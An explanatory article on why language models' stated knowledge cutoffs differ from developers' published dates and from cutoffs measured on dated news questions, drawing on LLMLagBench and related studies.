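# Gaps between a language model's stated knowledge cutoff and the recency of the knowledge it uses

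## Knowledge cutoffs and the dates that can disagree

A large language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. These models, the text-producing programs behind systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn nearly all they can state about the world from material their developers gathered before release. The cutoff matters to anyone who asks a model about a recent event or a changed law. It matters even more to researchers who test whether models can forecast, because a model isn't forecasting an event if its training data includes the result.

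Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff. A user can also ask the model for it, or test the model with questions about events in successive months to find where the correct answers run out. These methods often give different dates. For Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, the developer Anthropic reports a cutoff of January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and tests on dated news put the end of its knowledge at December 2024. Sonnet 4 could therefore answer questions about events from about eight months after the cutoff it gave. Its statement about itself seems to conflict with the knowledge it uses, but whether it does depends on what the dates measure and what kind of claim a model's statement about itself is.

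### How a model's knowledge comes to stop

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers feed a model text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting how each text continues. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the amount of text at more than ten trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model can more easily continue a sentence that begins "The winner of the election was" if its weights encode the winner's name, so learning to predict text also builds up facts in the weights.

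Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the data used in this stage for Gemini 3 Pro: instruction-tuning data (typically requests paired with good replies), reinforcement learning data (tasks on which the model's attempts earn a score) and human-preference data (people's judgements of which answer is better). This stage mostly shapes how the model answers questions, including questions about its own cutoff, but it can also add facts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a published cutoff may cover only the pretraining text, while preference data collected later adds a little information about subsequent events.

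The developer fixes a model's weights when training ends, so the model's knowledge becomes more out of date the longer it stays in use. Anthropic's page *Claude Opus 5* lists a cutoff of May 2026, a release date of 24 July 2026 and Anthropic's promise not to retire the model before 24 July 2027. Opus 5 was therefore about two months out of date at release and will be about fourteen months out of date by the earliest date Anthropic may retire it.

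A model can still get newer facts from the text it is given. A search tool adds its results to the conversation. The system prompt, which the developer or operator places before the conversation, can also supply a few newer facts. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from the system prompt of Opus 5 about events of June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two other models to comply with US export controls. Anthropic wrote that the events fall after the training cutoff and that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Paleka and colleagues cite an older case, in which the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

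Measuring what a model knows from its weights alone therefore requires switching off search and controlling the system prompt. The release date is then a firm upper limit on how recent that knowledge can be, as Paleka and colleagues note, because the weights no longer change.

### Five dates

The *reported cutoff* is the date the developer publishes as the end of a model's training data. The *self-reported cutoff* is the date the model gives when asked for its knowledge cutoff. Both are single statements that are quick to obtain.

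The *effective cutoff*, which takes more work to determine, is the date up to which tests show that a model knows a given source, subject or set of facts. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measures it for an economic forecasting task. The test gives the model only a month and asks how things turned out, repeating the question twenty times for every month in the series. The effective cutoff is the last month for which the recall rate stays above one in ten. Other researchers use news questions or the wording of dated documents, and each method can give a different effective cutoff for the same model.

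The *claim boundary* is the date after which a model stops answering yes when asked whether it knows about particular events, such as who won a prize. Measuring it takes many such questions, and the result may differ from the cutoff date the model gives. A model might give April 2024 as its cutoff and still answer yes when asked whether it knows about an election that November.

The last date is the *assumed current date*, the date a model treats as the present when it answers, whether or not it states it. A model that calculates someone's age has to assume a current year, and a model that describes a past tournament as upcoming is assuming a date before the tournament. The assumed current date should be later than the cutoff, by anywhere from a couple of months to well over a year, as the Opus 5 dates show. A model can have its cutoff right and still get the current date wrong by treating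 the cutoff as today.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic publishes two dates for many of its models. In the late-2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" marks the end of the broader range of data that went into training. The practice grew out of a footnote. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Models overview* had a single row for the training-data cutoff, with a note that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had trained on public information through November 2024 but had a knowledge cutoff at the end of October. The distance between the two dates has varied a good deal since:

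| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 |

A reader who looks up a model's reported cutoff may find either of two dates. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's developer documentation gives February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff, while its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only July 2025. The reported date can also change after release. In mid-2025, Anthropic gave March 2025 as the date up to which Sonnet 4's knowledge was most extensive and reliable, but by October it had changed that date to January. The model itself had not changed, since Anthropic does not alter a dated version after release. A study that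 measured Sonnet 4 against its reported cutoff would therefore have found a gap two months wider in summer than in autumn. More recently, Anthropic has gone back to giving one date in its main model comparison. A 2026 version of its *Models overview* shows June 2026 for each of four models and refers readers elsewhere for the two underlying dates.

OpenAI gives a single knowledge cutoff for each model, specified to the day. The *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026, and *Compare models* lists 18 May and 1 June 2026 for two newer models. These dates don't show how much each model learned about the weeks before its cutoff.

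Google's developer list, *Gemini models*, also gives one cutoff per model, such as January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google gives more detail in a model card, a document that describes a model's data, tests and limits. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the cutoff is March 2026, but in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The two dates are fourteen months apart, and Google does not name the domains. A likely cause is that Google builds new Gemini models on older ones. January 2025 is the cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, the base of the model family, and newer data may have updated only some subjects.

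European law has added another date, the latest one on which a developer acquired training data. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a field for this date. For Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the datasets have varying cutoff dates and that it acquired some of the data as late as July 2026, two months after the training-data cutoff in its documentation. Both dates can be correct, because a company can buy an old archive in July, and the summary also covers prompts and preference data from post-training. But Anthropic also lists July 2026 as the end of its web crawling, and it doesn't reconcile the dates in either document. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google entered the model's knowledge cutoff in the same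 field and noted that it may update models later.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counts 80 published training summaries and 46 models that need one but appear to lack it. Some models without a summary still have a stated cutoff, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Haiku 4.5, which are both among the 46. The clearest case of a developer that published no cutoff at all is the French company Mistral, which Paleka and colleagues named in 2025. AIAL has since found training summaries for several Mistral models, though it grades them as middling. Where a developer gives no date, a tester can still compare the cutoff a model states with the recency of its knowledge, but the only outside check is the release date.

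### What is stated, what is used, and three readings of the gap

Here, a model's "stated" knowledge means its answers about its cutoff, the present date, or whether it knows about an event. Its "used" knowledge is the knowledge that appears in its other answers. If a model names the winner of an election held in November 2024, it has used knowledge from that month, regardless of the cutoff it states.

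Few of a model's self-descriptions can be compared with its behaviour as directly as its self-reported cutoff. To test a model's claim that it is cautious, or that it weighed both sides of a question, a tester would first have to define the quality claimed and then find a scale for comparing the claim with the behaviour. Events already have dates, so the self-reported cutoff and the effective cutoff fall on the same timeline, and the gap between them has a direction and a size in months. The developer's date gives a third point that depends on neither. Testers can also repeat the measurement with fresh questions, because the supply of dated events is practically endless.

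The timeline makes the matter look tidier than it is, because a model may have no single correct cutoff date. The Gemini card and Jia's results both suggest this. Across 15 models from seven developers, Jia found effective cutoffs on the forecasting task up to eight months earlier than the reported ones, and argues that the cutoff worth measuring is always the one for the task at hand. A self-reported date somewhat earlier than the developer's could therefore be a fair summary of where a model's knowledge thins out. That explanation does not apply to Sonnet 4, whose self-reported cutoff of April 2024 is nine months before even the more conservative of Anthropic's two dates.

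Such a mismatch may come from the test itself. If the questions are guessable, the model seems to know more than it does. Three small models in Jia's study answered no better than chance, so the "cutoffs" the procedure gave them measured only guessing, and Jia reports them as undefined. A test can just as easily place the effective cutoff too early, which happens when the training data barely covers its subject. The tester may also have misunderstood what the reported date means.

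Another reading is that the model holds two conflicting beliefs. "Belief" here can mean stored information that affects many different answers, including answers to questions that don't mention it, and need not imply consciousness. On this reading, the weights encode both a claim such as "my knowledge ends in April 2024" and facts from later months. The model would decline questions about the summer of 2024 because of the claim, but would use the later facts whenever nothing triggered the claim.

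The remaining possibility is that the self-reported cutoff is a learned phrase that expresses no belief. Post-training would have taught the model to answer a certain kind of question with a sentence containing a date. Nothing else in the model's behaviour would then depend on that date, and we might expect the date to change with the wording of the question.

A small experiment by Paleka and colleagues shows how hard it can be to choose between cutoff dates. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, which matched OpenAI's documentation. When the researchers asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added one line to the system prompt that put the cutoff at November 2023, and the model correctly replied that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting's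 date had become public only on 8 November.

The added line contained nothing about Biden or Xi, so the model's first denial cannot have come simply from having nothing to say. The result fits fairly well with the model holding two conflicting beliefs, with its assumed cutoff determining which facts it would admit to knowing. It fits less well with the cutoff date being an empty phrase, since the date clearly affected another answer, although the model may only have been going along with its instructions. The researchers also concede that the test may be flawed, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October 2023 and GPT-4o could have guessed the day. One question about one meeting is not enough to tell these explanations apart. That would take many dated questions, a way to rule out guessing, and an account of where a model could have got a date for its own cutoff.

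## Why a model has little evidence about its own cutoff

A model cannot look up when its training data ends. Any date it gives has to come from its pretraining text, its post-training examples or the conversation. The pretraining text is by far the largest of these, but people wrote all of it before the model existed, so almost none of it mentions when that model's data ends.

A pretrained model is just as bad at naming the current year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested two small OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. Before post-training, the models' average answers fell between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023, and they typically gave the year they chose a probability of about 5%. A model's weights can still reflect where its data ends even when its direct answers don't. Across 13 pretrained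 models, the year at which the preferred verb changed from past to present or future tense was, on average, within about ten months of the true cutoff.

### Copying the cutoff of an earlier assistant

Pretraining text contains a lot about earlier assistants. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, articles and pasted conversations repeated its statement that its knowledge ended in September 2021. A newer model trained on such text learns that "September 2021" is likely to follow when someone asks an AI assistant for its cutoff. A model can also learn the date during post-training if its developer uses conversations generated by an older model as examples.

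The dates that models give are at least compatible with this. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) lists September 2021 as OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b gave the same month as their own cutoff, although the reported date for both was July 2024. OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, also gave September 2021, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in some of its answers. Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Amazon's Nova Pro, from three other companies, gave October 2023, the published cutoff of GPT-4o, although their knowledge of news extended well into 2024.

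Copying is still a conjecture, and Pęzik and colleagues don't propose it. They suggest that OpenAI may have tuned gpt-oss-120b to be very cautious about what it claims to know, or that the model is poor at assessing itself. Caution would explain an early date, but not why models from different companies give the same one. A few matches among 35 models could be chance, though, particularly when most of the plausible answers fall within three or four years. A better test would be to remove every statement of another assistant's cutoff from an open training corpus, retrain, and see whether the answer changes.

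If copying is the cause, the stated cutoff will usually be too early, because the assistants described in the training text are older than the model trained on it. Stated cutoffs should also cluster around those of widely discussed assistants, whatever the new model's own data contains.

### What post-training teaches

Developers can supply the missing date in post-training, most simply by including examples in which a user asks for the cutoff and the assistant gives the right month. Meta may have done this with its Llama models, since the four that Pęzik and colleagues tested gave exactly the cutoffs Meta reports. But Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Llama 3's system prompt includes the current date, and a prompt could also supply the cutoff.

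A model can also learn a date that nobody intended to teach it. After the first step of post-training, the OLMo 2 models named 2023 as the current year on every prompt that van Adrichem and colleagues tried, and 2023 was also the most frequent year in the post-training examples. When the researchers retrained the smaller model without any years in the examples, its answer changed to 2021. It seems reasonable to expect something similar for cutoffs, though the researchers only asked about the current year.

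Developers may also teach a model the wrong cutoff date. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026), an outsider's account of how the large laboratories work, describes post-training teams developing their methods on the latest finished base model while the next one is still in pretraining. Examples written for the older model could easily carry its cutoff into the newer one. A developer might also choose an early date on purpose, because a model that overstates its knowledge is more likely to invent events. Both suggestions are conjecture, since the companies publish little about these training examples.

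A taught date, unlike copying, can make a model place the end of its knowledge too late as easily as too early. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know financial facts up to early 2023, although its accuracy on them fell to chance after mid-2021. Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023, so the model's claims ended closer to the official date than its knowledge did.

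### Why the last months look thin

A model that was taught no cutoff date, and has no other assistant's date to copy, could still try to estimate its cutoff by finding the point at which its knowledge drops sharply. This method is biased because people keep writing about a month's events for years afterward. An election produces news reports within hours, then analyses, court rulings, memoirs and encyclopedia articles. Training data that ends a month after the election contains only the earliest of this text.

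A simple formula gives a feel for the size of the effect. It is an illustration, and no one has fitted it to data. Let the share of all the text that will ever exist about an event, as it stands *s* months afterwards, be

1 − exp(−*s*/12).

On this assumption, 8% of the text that will eventually be written about a given month exists after one month, 39% after six months, 63% after a year and 86% after two years. A model's training data would therefore contain less than a tenth of the eventual coverage of the month before the cutoff, but about 95% of the coverage of a month three years earlier.

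Suppose the model places its cutoff at the last month that has at least half of its eventual coverage. Setting the formula equal to one half gives *s* = 12 × ln 2, so the estimate would be about 8.3 months too early. A 90% threshold would make it nearly 28 months too early, and a 10% threshold only five or six weeks too early. The direction of the error is therefore much more certain than its size. A model with information about this bias could correct for it by moving its initial estimate later.

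*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early evidence for thin coverage. The researchers used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored models' answers against the facts of each year. Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

Llama 2 evidently held a good deal of recent knowledge that it didn't use by default. Zhao and colleagues trained it further on the 2022 answers to some questions, choosing ones it already had some chance of getting right. Its score against the 2022 answers to other questions then rose by up to 62%, even though the questions mentioned no date. Even with such training, the models did better when the target year was 2021 than when it was 2022. The researchers point out that Llama 2's training data covered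 only part of 2022. They also speculate that recent years appear less often in pretraining text, but leave checking this to future work. Ai2, which develops OLMo, cites old pages that survive in recent web crawls as a reason for stale knowledge. Such pages would further increase the share of older information.

Shankar makes the same argument about newer models. He gave them multiple-choice quizzes on what happened on particular days, and found that accuracy declines gradually around the cutoff. He attributes this partly to recent events being underrepresented in training data, and partly to models' ability to guess what will happen shortly after their data ends. That ability would make the decline gradual even if the data covered every period up to the cutoff equally, so the decline alone isn't enough to tell the two effects apart.

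Developers may also be able to counteract the thinning. Anthropic's two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 are five months apart, which is about what we would expect from the accumulation argument. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 for both dates, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for both. Perhaps Anthropic now adds enough recent text to make up for the shortage, or perhaps it has changed how it sets the reliable date. Even where coverage does thin out, it is only a conjecture that a model works out its cutoff from how much it knows about each month, since it may just repeat a date.

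### Today is later than the cutoff

Even a model that identifies its cutoff correctly has little evidence about the current date, because all of its training data predates its public release. Pretraining documents date from before the cutoff, and post-training examples are only sometimes newer. Any mention of a date after the release has to be part of a plan, a forecast or fiction. This may be one reason a model defaults to a date in the past and treats the true date as hypothetical when it encounters it.

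If a model assumes that today is its cutoff date, the size of its error depends on when it is released and how long people use it. If a model is released 4 months after its cutoff and used evenly for the next 12 months, the first questions arrive 4 months after the cutoff and the last ones 16 months after it. The model will therefore be 4 + 12/2 = 10 months behind on average.

Claude Fable 5 comes close to this example. Anthropic lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. The same calculation gives about eight months for Fable 5.1, which has a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. Paleka and colleagues observed that reported cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. The delay before release may therefore be shrinking more generally, which would leave time in use as most of the gap.

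The best guess at the current year can also be well past anything in the training data, as it is for Fable 5.1. Anthropic promises to keep the model available until at least 1 September 2027. If use were even over the twelve months before that date, four months of it would fall in 2026 and eight in 2027, so a model in this position that had to name the current year without any help should say 2027, although its data ends in the middle of 2026. Use is unlikely to be even. Anthropic already lists a successor, Fable 5.2, among its current models, and if most users switch quickly, the average question will come earlier. If Fable 5.1 is retired after September 2027, the average question will come later.

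The two errors add up. Suppose a model's data ends in January 2026, but thin coverage leads it to place its cutoff eight months early, and it then treats that estimated cutoff as the current date. In late November 2026, it would answer questions as though the date were May 2025, a year and a half behind. To estimate the date sensibly, it would have to move its apparent cutoff later and then add the typical delay between cutoff and use.

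Developers can supply the dates so that the model doesn't have to estimate them. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives a cutoff at the end of June 2026 and has a slot that software fills with the current date and time. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. It also tells Claude that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so an earlier message that gives a different cutoff may be correct for the model that wrote it.

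This help does not reach every user. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the published prompts apply to its own apps and not to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Willison found that nearly all providers' system prompts include the current date, but when he called Claude Opus 4 through the API without such a prompt, it could not name its version. OpenAI, by contrast, adds the real date to every API request, so Shankar had to leave its recent models out of a comparison of the dates models assume.

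The explanations can all be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Direction of error | Effect of correct dates in the system prompt | Effect of post-training data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies an earlier assistant's cutoff | Usually too early, at a familiar date | Corrects the stated cutoff | Examples with the right date remove the error | Conjecture; some matching dates |
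| Post-training teaches a date | Either way, or none | Overrides the taught date if the model follows the prompt | Stated date follows the examples | Shown for the current year in small models; conjecture for most cutoffs |
| The last months are thinly covered | Too early | Corrects the stated cutoff but adds no knowledge of those months | Can bring out newer facts the model already holds | Some evidence of thin coverage; conjecture that models judge their cutoff by it |
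| The model takes its cutoff for today | Assumed date too early, by more the longer the model is in use | Corrects the stated date | Examples could teach it to allow for the delay | The delay is certain; whether a model ignores it needs testing |

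## Stated cutoffs compared with answers about dated news

Most of these explanations predict that a model will state a cutoff that is too early. Testing this prediction requires many models and, ideally, three dates for each: the reported cutoff, the self-reported cutoff and a measured cutoff. In November 2025, Pęzik and colleagues gathered as many of these dates as they could for 35 models, using a news test they call LLMLagBench.

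### How the test finds a cutoff

The researchers started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025 and grouped them by story. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, drafted about 8,400 questions from selected stories. The researchers then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713. They kept a question only if nobody could reliably have answered it before the event was in the news. This allowed a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death, but ruled out one about the date of Cinco de Mayo and one from an April 2022 article about who had won the previous year's Grand National.

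This leaves about seven questions a week for almost five years. Nearly two thirds come from four British outlets, and more than a third from The Independent alone, so the test measures knowledge of what the British and American press covered.

Each model receives each question with instructions to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the answer with a reference answer. It gives 2 points if the two fully agree, 1 if they partly agree and 0 if they have nothing in common. It counts refusals, including evasive replies, in a separate pass.

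To check the judge, the researchers compared its scores with those of two people on 500 questions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 with one person and 0.83 with the other. If raters would agree on 40% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.81 means that they agree on about 89%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the judge's settings to maximise this agreement.

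A model's scores should drop where its training data ends. To find the drop, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in order of event date and apply PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012. PELT looks for breaks, which are dates at which the average score shifts. In its standard form for this purpose, it chooses the number of breaks, *m*, and their positions to make the following sum as small as possible:

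Σ (*y* − *ȳ*)² + *βm*

Here *y* is the score on one question, and *ȳ* is the average score in its segment, the stretch between two neighbouring breaks. The first term, the squared error, measures how far the scores lie from their segment averages. Extra breaks can always reduce it, because shorter segments fit the scores more closely. The second term therefore adds a penalty, *β*, for every break, so a break is worth including only if it reduces the squared error by more than *β*.

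PELT finds the best set of breaks without trying every combination. It works through the scores in date order and records the lowest possible cost up to each point, reusing the costs it has already found. It also discards earlier positions once they can no longer be the most recent break in the best solution.

Another public benchmark, CutoffBench, uses a simpler method. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it marks answers about sports results and financial series as right or wrong and finds where accuracy crosses a threshold. This method gives one cutoff per model, while PELT can return several.

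### The dates side by side

Of the 35 models, 23 have both a reported and a self-reported cutoff. Seventeen gave a date earlier than the reported one, six gave the same month, and none gave a later date. Among the 17, the median gap is 13 months. It ranges from one month for Cohere's Command A to 34 months for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. A selection shows the variety:

| Model | Reported cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Last measured break |
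|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 |
| Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | April 2024 |
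| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | none | December 2023 | July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | none | November 2024 | July 2024 |

The 17 early dates are weaker evidence than they appear. They come from only seven developers, and models from the same developer probably share training examples. Some of the reported dates are also doubtful. The date for Kimi K2 comes from another company's page rather than from its developer, Moonshot. Jamba Large 1.7 has two reported dates, and the later one falls after the release date in the same table. Models also have more room to err early than late, because they can choose from several past years, while usually only a few months separate a model's cutoff from its release. Even so, the pattern holds for every developer except Meta, whose four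 models all matched.

Some of the early self-reports may be fair summaries of what the models know. The measured cutoff was earlier than the reported one for 17 of the 23 models, though these are not exactly the same 17 that gave an early date. Six of the models that gave an early date came closer to the measured cutoff than the reported date did. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave July 2024, while its measured cutoff was June 2024 and Google reports January 2025.

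Measured cutoffs are available for 34 of the 35 models, including those without a reported date. The self-reported cutoff was earlier than the last measured break for 21 models, later for nine and in the same month for three. The self-report for the remaining model, Mixtral 8x22B, included only a year. Early dates are still more common, but the errors are now in both directions.

Comparisons between related models suggest that a model's stated cutoff often has little to do with what it knows. Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 have the same measured breaks, but Medium 3 gave a cutoff seven months before the last break and Medium 3.1 gave one four months after it. Three DeepSeek models whose scores all fell in July 2024 gave cutoffs of September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. Google's two Gemma 3 models both gave exactly 9 November 2023, although the larger one's knowledge extended four months later.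 If the models estimated their cutoffs from their own knowledge, we would expect the stated dates to change with the measured breaks.

The same reasoning applies to Meta's exact matches. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both gave December 2023, although their measured cutoffs are both earlier and six months apart. The date must have come from either post-training or the chat template, the fixed text that software adds around a conversation before passing it to the model. If the template has a line that states the cutoff, a match shows only that the model can repeat the date it was given. Asking the same question with that line removed would show whether the date came from the template.

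### Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b

The cutoff that xAI's Grok-4 gives for itself is about a year too early. It is October 2023 in the researchers' table and November 2023 in their text, while xAI's reported cutoff is November 2024. The model's answers about dated news fit the reported cutoff well. Its average score was about 1.7 out of 2 for news until late 2024. PELT placed breaks at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and the refusal rate rose from 6.5% before them to 77% after them.

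Grok-4 also showed no sign of applying the October 2023 cutoff it gave. On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, it averaged 1.68 on events from 2023 and 1.60 on events from January to October 2024. A model that applied the cutoff would have declined most questions about 2024, but Grok-4 rarely answered "I don't know", although it was allowed to. Its stated cutoff therefore seems more like a learned phrase than a limit applied to its other answers.

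Claude Sonnet 4 has two breaks, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after the second, while its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. The second break is one month before the earlier of Anthropic's two dates. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, after which Anthropic made selective updates or added limited newer data.

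The two breaks are not equally secure. If a segment splits into parts with *n*₁ and *n*₂ questions and average scores *a* and *b*, the squared error falls by

*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) × (*a* − *b*)²

If the questions are spread evenly over time, Sonnet 4's three segments contain roughly 760, 650 and 300 questions. The first break then reduces the squared error by about 36 and the second by about 159. The penalty needed to make PELT drop the second break would therefore be more than four times the penalty needed to make it drop the first.

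Sonnet 4's monthly scores also don't fit the idea that knowledge declines in steps. They fell to 0.54 in April 2024, then rose to 1.21 in November, just before the final drop. The model gave April 2024 as its own cutoff. It may have chosen that date because its knowledge of that month was weak, but an inherited date would explain the answer just as well, since April 2024 is also the reported cutoff of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whatever the date's origin, Sonnet 4 still answered questions about later events, and did better on them.

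Of these three models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b stated the cutoff furthest from the other two dates. It gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff and almost three years before July 2024, which the researchers list as OpenAI's date. An error of a month or two in OpenAI's date would barely change that gap. The model's average score was slightly higher for 2022 than for 2021, so its answers show no sign of a September 2021 cutoff.

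The measured cutoff of gpt-oss-120b is less clear. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at the break, but it refused only 32.2% of later questions, so it must have been guessing at many of them. It averaged 0.24 on events from 2024 and 0.11 on events from 2025. Its training data should contain nothing from 2025, so 0.11 is a rough estimate of the score from guessing. The higher score for 2024 suggests that the model has some knowledge of events after its measured cutoff, though questions from that year may also have been easier to guess.

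### When refusals hide knowledge

A news test like this one measures the answers a model gives. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about events after its stated cutoff, its scores will fall to zero at that date even if its weights contain later facts. The measured cutoff will then match the stated one because the developer used the stated cutoff to decide which questions the model should decline.

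GPT-4o may be such a case. Its LLMLagBench score fell from 0.97 for October 2023, its stated and reported cutoff, to 0.07 for November, and it refused 99% of questions after that drop. Paleka and colleagues found that the same August 2024 version denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onward. Their question about Biden and Xi showed that such a denial can depend on the cutoff the model assumes, which LLMLagBench does not vary.

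Grok-4's answers went beyond the early cutoff it stated, whereas GPT-4o's answers kept to its stated cutoff, even though it may have had later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that a model has no later knowledge. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the reported cutoff when testing forecasts.

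Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are harder to interpret. Its score dropped from 0.57 in June 2024 to zero in July, its stated cutoff, and it refused 99% of the questions after its last break. It may have learned about news from the remaining months before Google's reported cutoff of January 2025 but been trained to refuse questions about it. But the older Gemini 2.0 Flash has a reported cutoff of June 2024 and its scores collapsed in the same month, so the newer model may have learned little about later news.

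Training after pretraining can move a measured cutoff. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B is a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so both have the same pretraining data. On the leaderboard, Pęzik and colleagues found breaks in February and September 2023 for Meta's model but only the February one for NVIDIA's, which puts the apparent end of its knowledge seven months earlier. For March 2023, Meta's model scored 0.93 and NVIDIA's 0.18. NVIDIA's training may have made the model less likely to answer, or it may have damaged its knowledge of recent events.

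To separate the two, one could rerun the 1,713 questions with a later cutoff in the system prompt, as Paleka and colleagues did for a single meeting. One could also require an answer from a list of options, which prevents refusal but adds guessing.

### What a break can mean

Pęzik and colleagues interpret multiple breaks as possible traces of separate training phases. However, eleven models from nine developers have their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase within a week of each other, so something the models have in common would be a better explanation.

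They were tested on the same questions, and the leaderboard's monthly scores show that those for March 2023 were unusually hard. Grok-4 fell from 1.96 in February to 1.54 in March and recovered to 1.77 in April. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 1.61 to 1.11 and was back to 1.54 by May. Neither model has a break there. Scores for models from many developers also dipped in August 2021. A hard month could make PELT more likely to place a break at the month's start or end, particularly if a model's scores were already drifting downward.

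Some models' scores stayed lower for the rest of 2023, which a single hard month can't explain. Perhaps the later questions concern more obscure events, or the web text that many developers use contains less news from after early 2023. Google's stronger Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.78 on events from 2022 and 1.80 on those from 2023, so the later questions were answerable. But a model with a nearly perfect memory for news would do well on obscure events too, so we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

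PELT can also turn a gradual decline into steps. Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 1.71 in January 2023 to 0.54 in July and August, then to zero in September. PELT divides this decline with two breaks, in April and August. The decline could just as well come from thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff, with no change in training phase.

Guesses and judging errors are a smaller problem. One question asked which of two players won a tennis semi-final, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. The judge might also accept a plausible wrong answer, such as that the boxer George Foreman is still alive. To estimate the effect, Pęzik and colleagues looked at how PLLuM, a version of Mistral Small 3.2 with further pretraining, answered 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It received the full two points on 7.9% of them and one point on 10.7%, an average of about 0.27. The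 original Mistral model attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got them all wrong.

Errors of this size are too small to obscure a fall from 1.7 to almost zero. They matter more for weak models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose average score fell only from 0.36 to 0.14. Small differences between measured dates deserve little weight anyway. For example, the break for gpt-oss-20b is in September 2023 on the leaderboard, two months later than in the original paper.

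### Newer models

In August 2026, the leaderboard still had no models released that year. It had added several from late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, whose measured cutoff of December 2024 is one month before its reported cutoff. For Claude Opus 4.5, the last break is in January 2025, seven months before its listed cutoff. The questions stop in October 2025, so the test could not measure a cutoff that fell in 2026.

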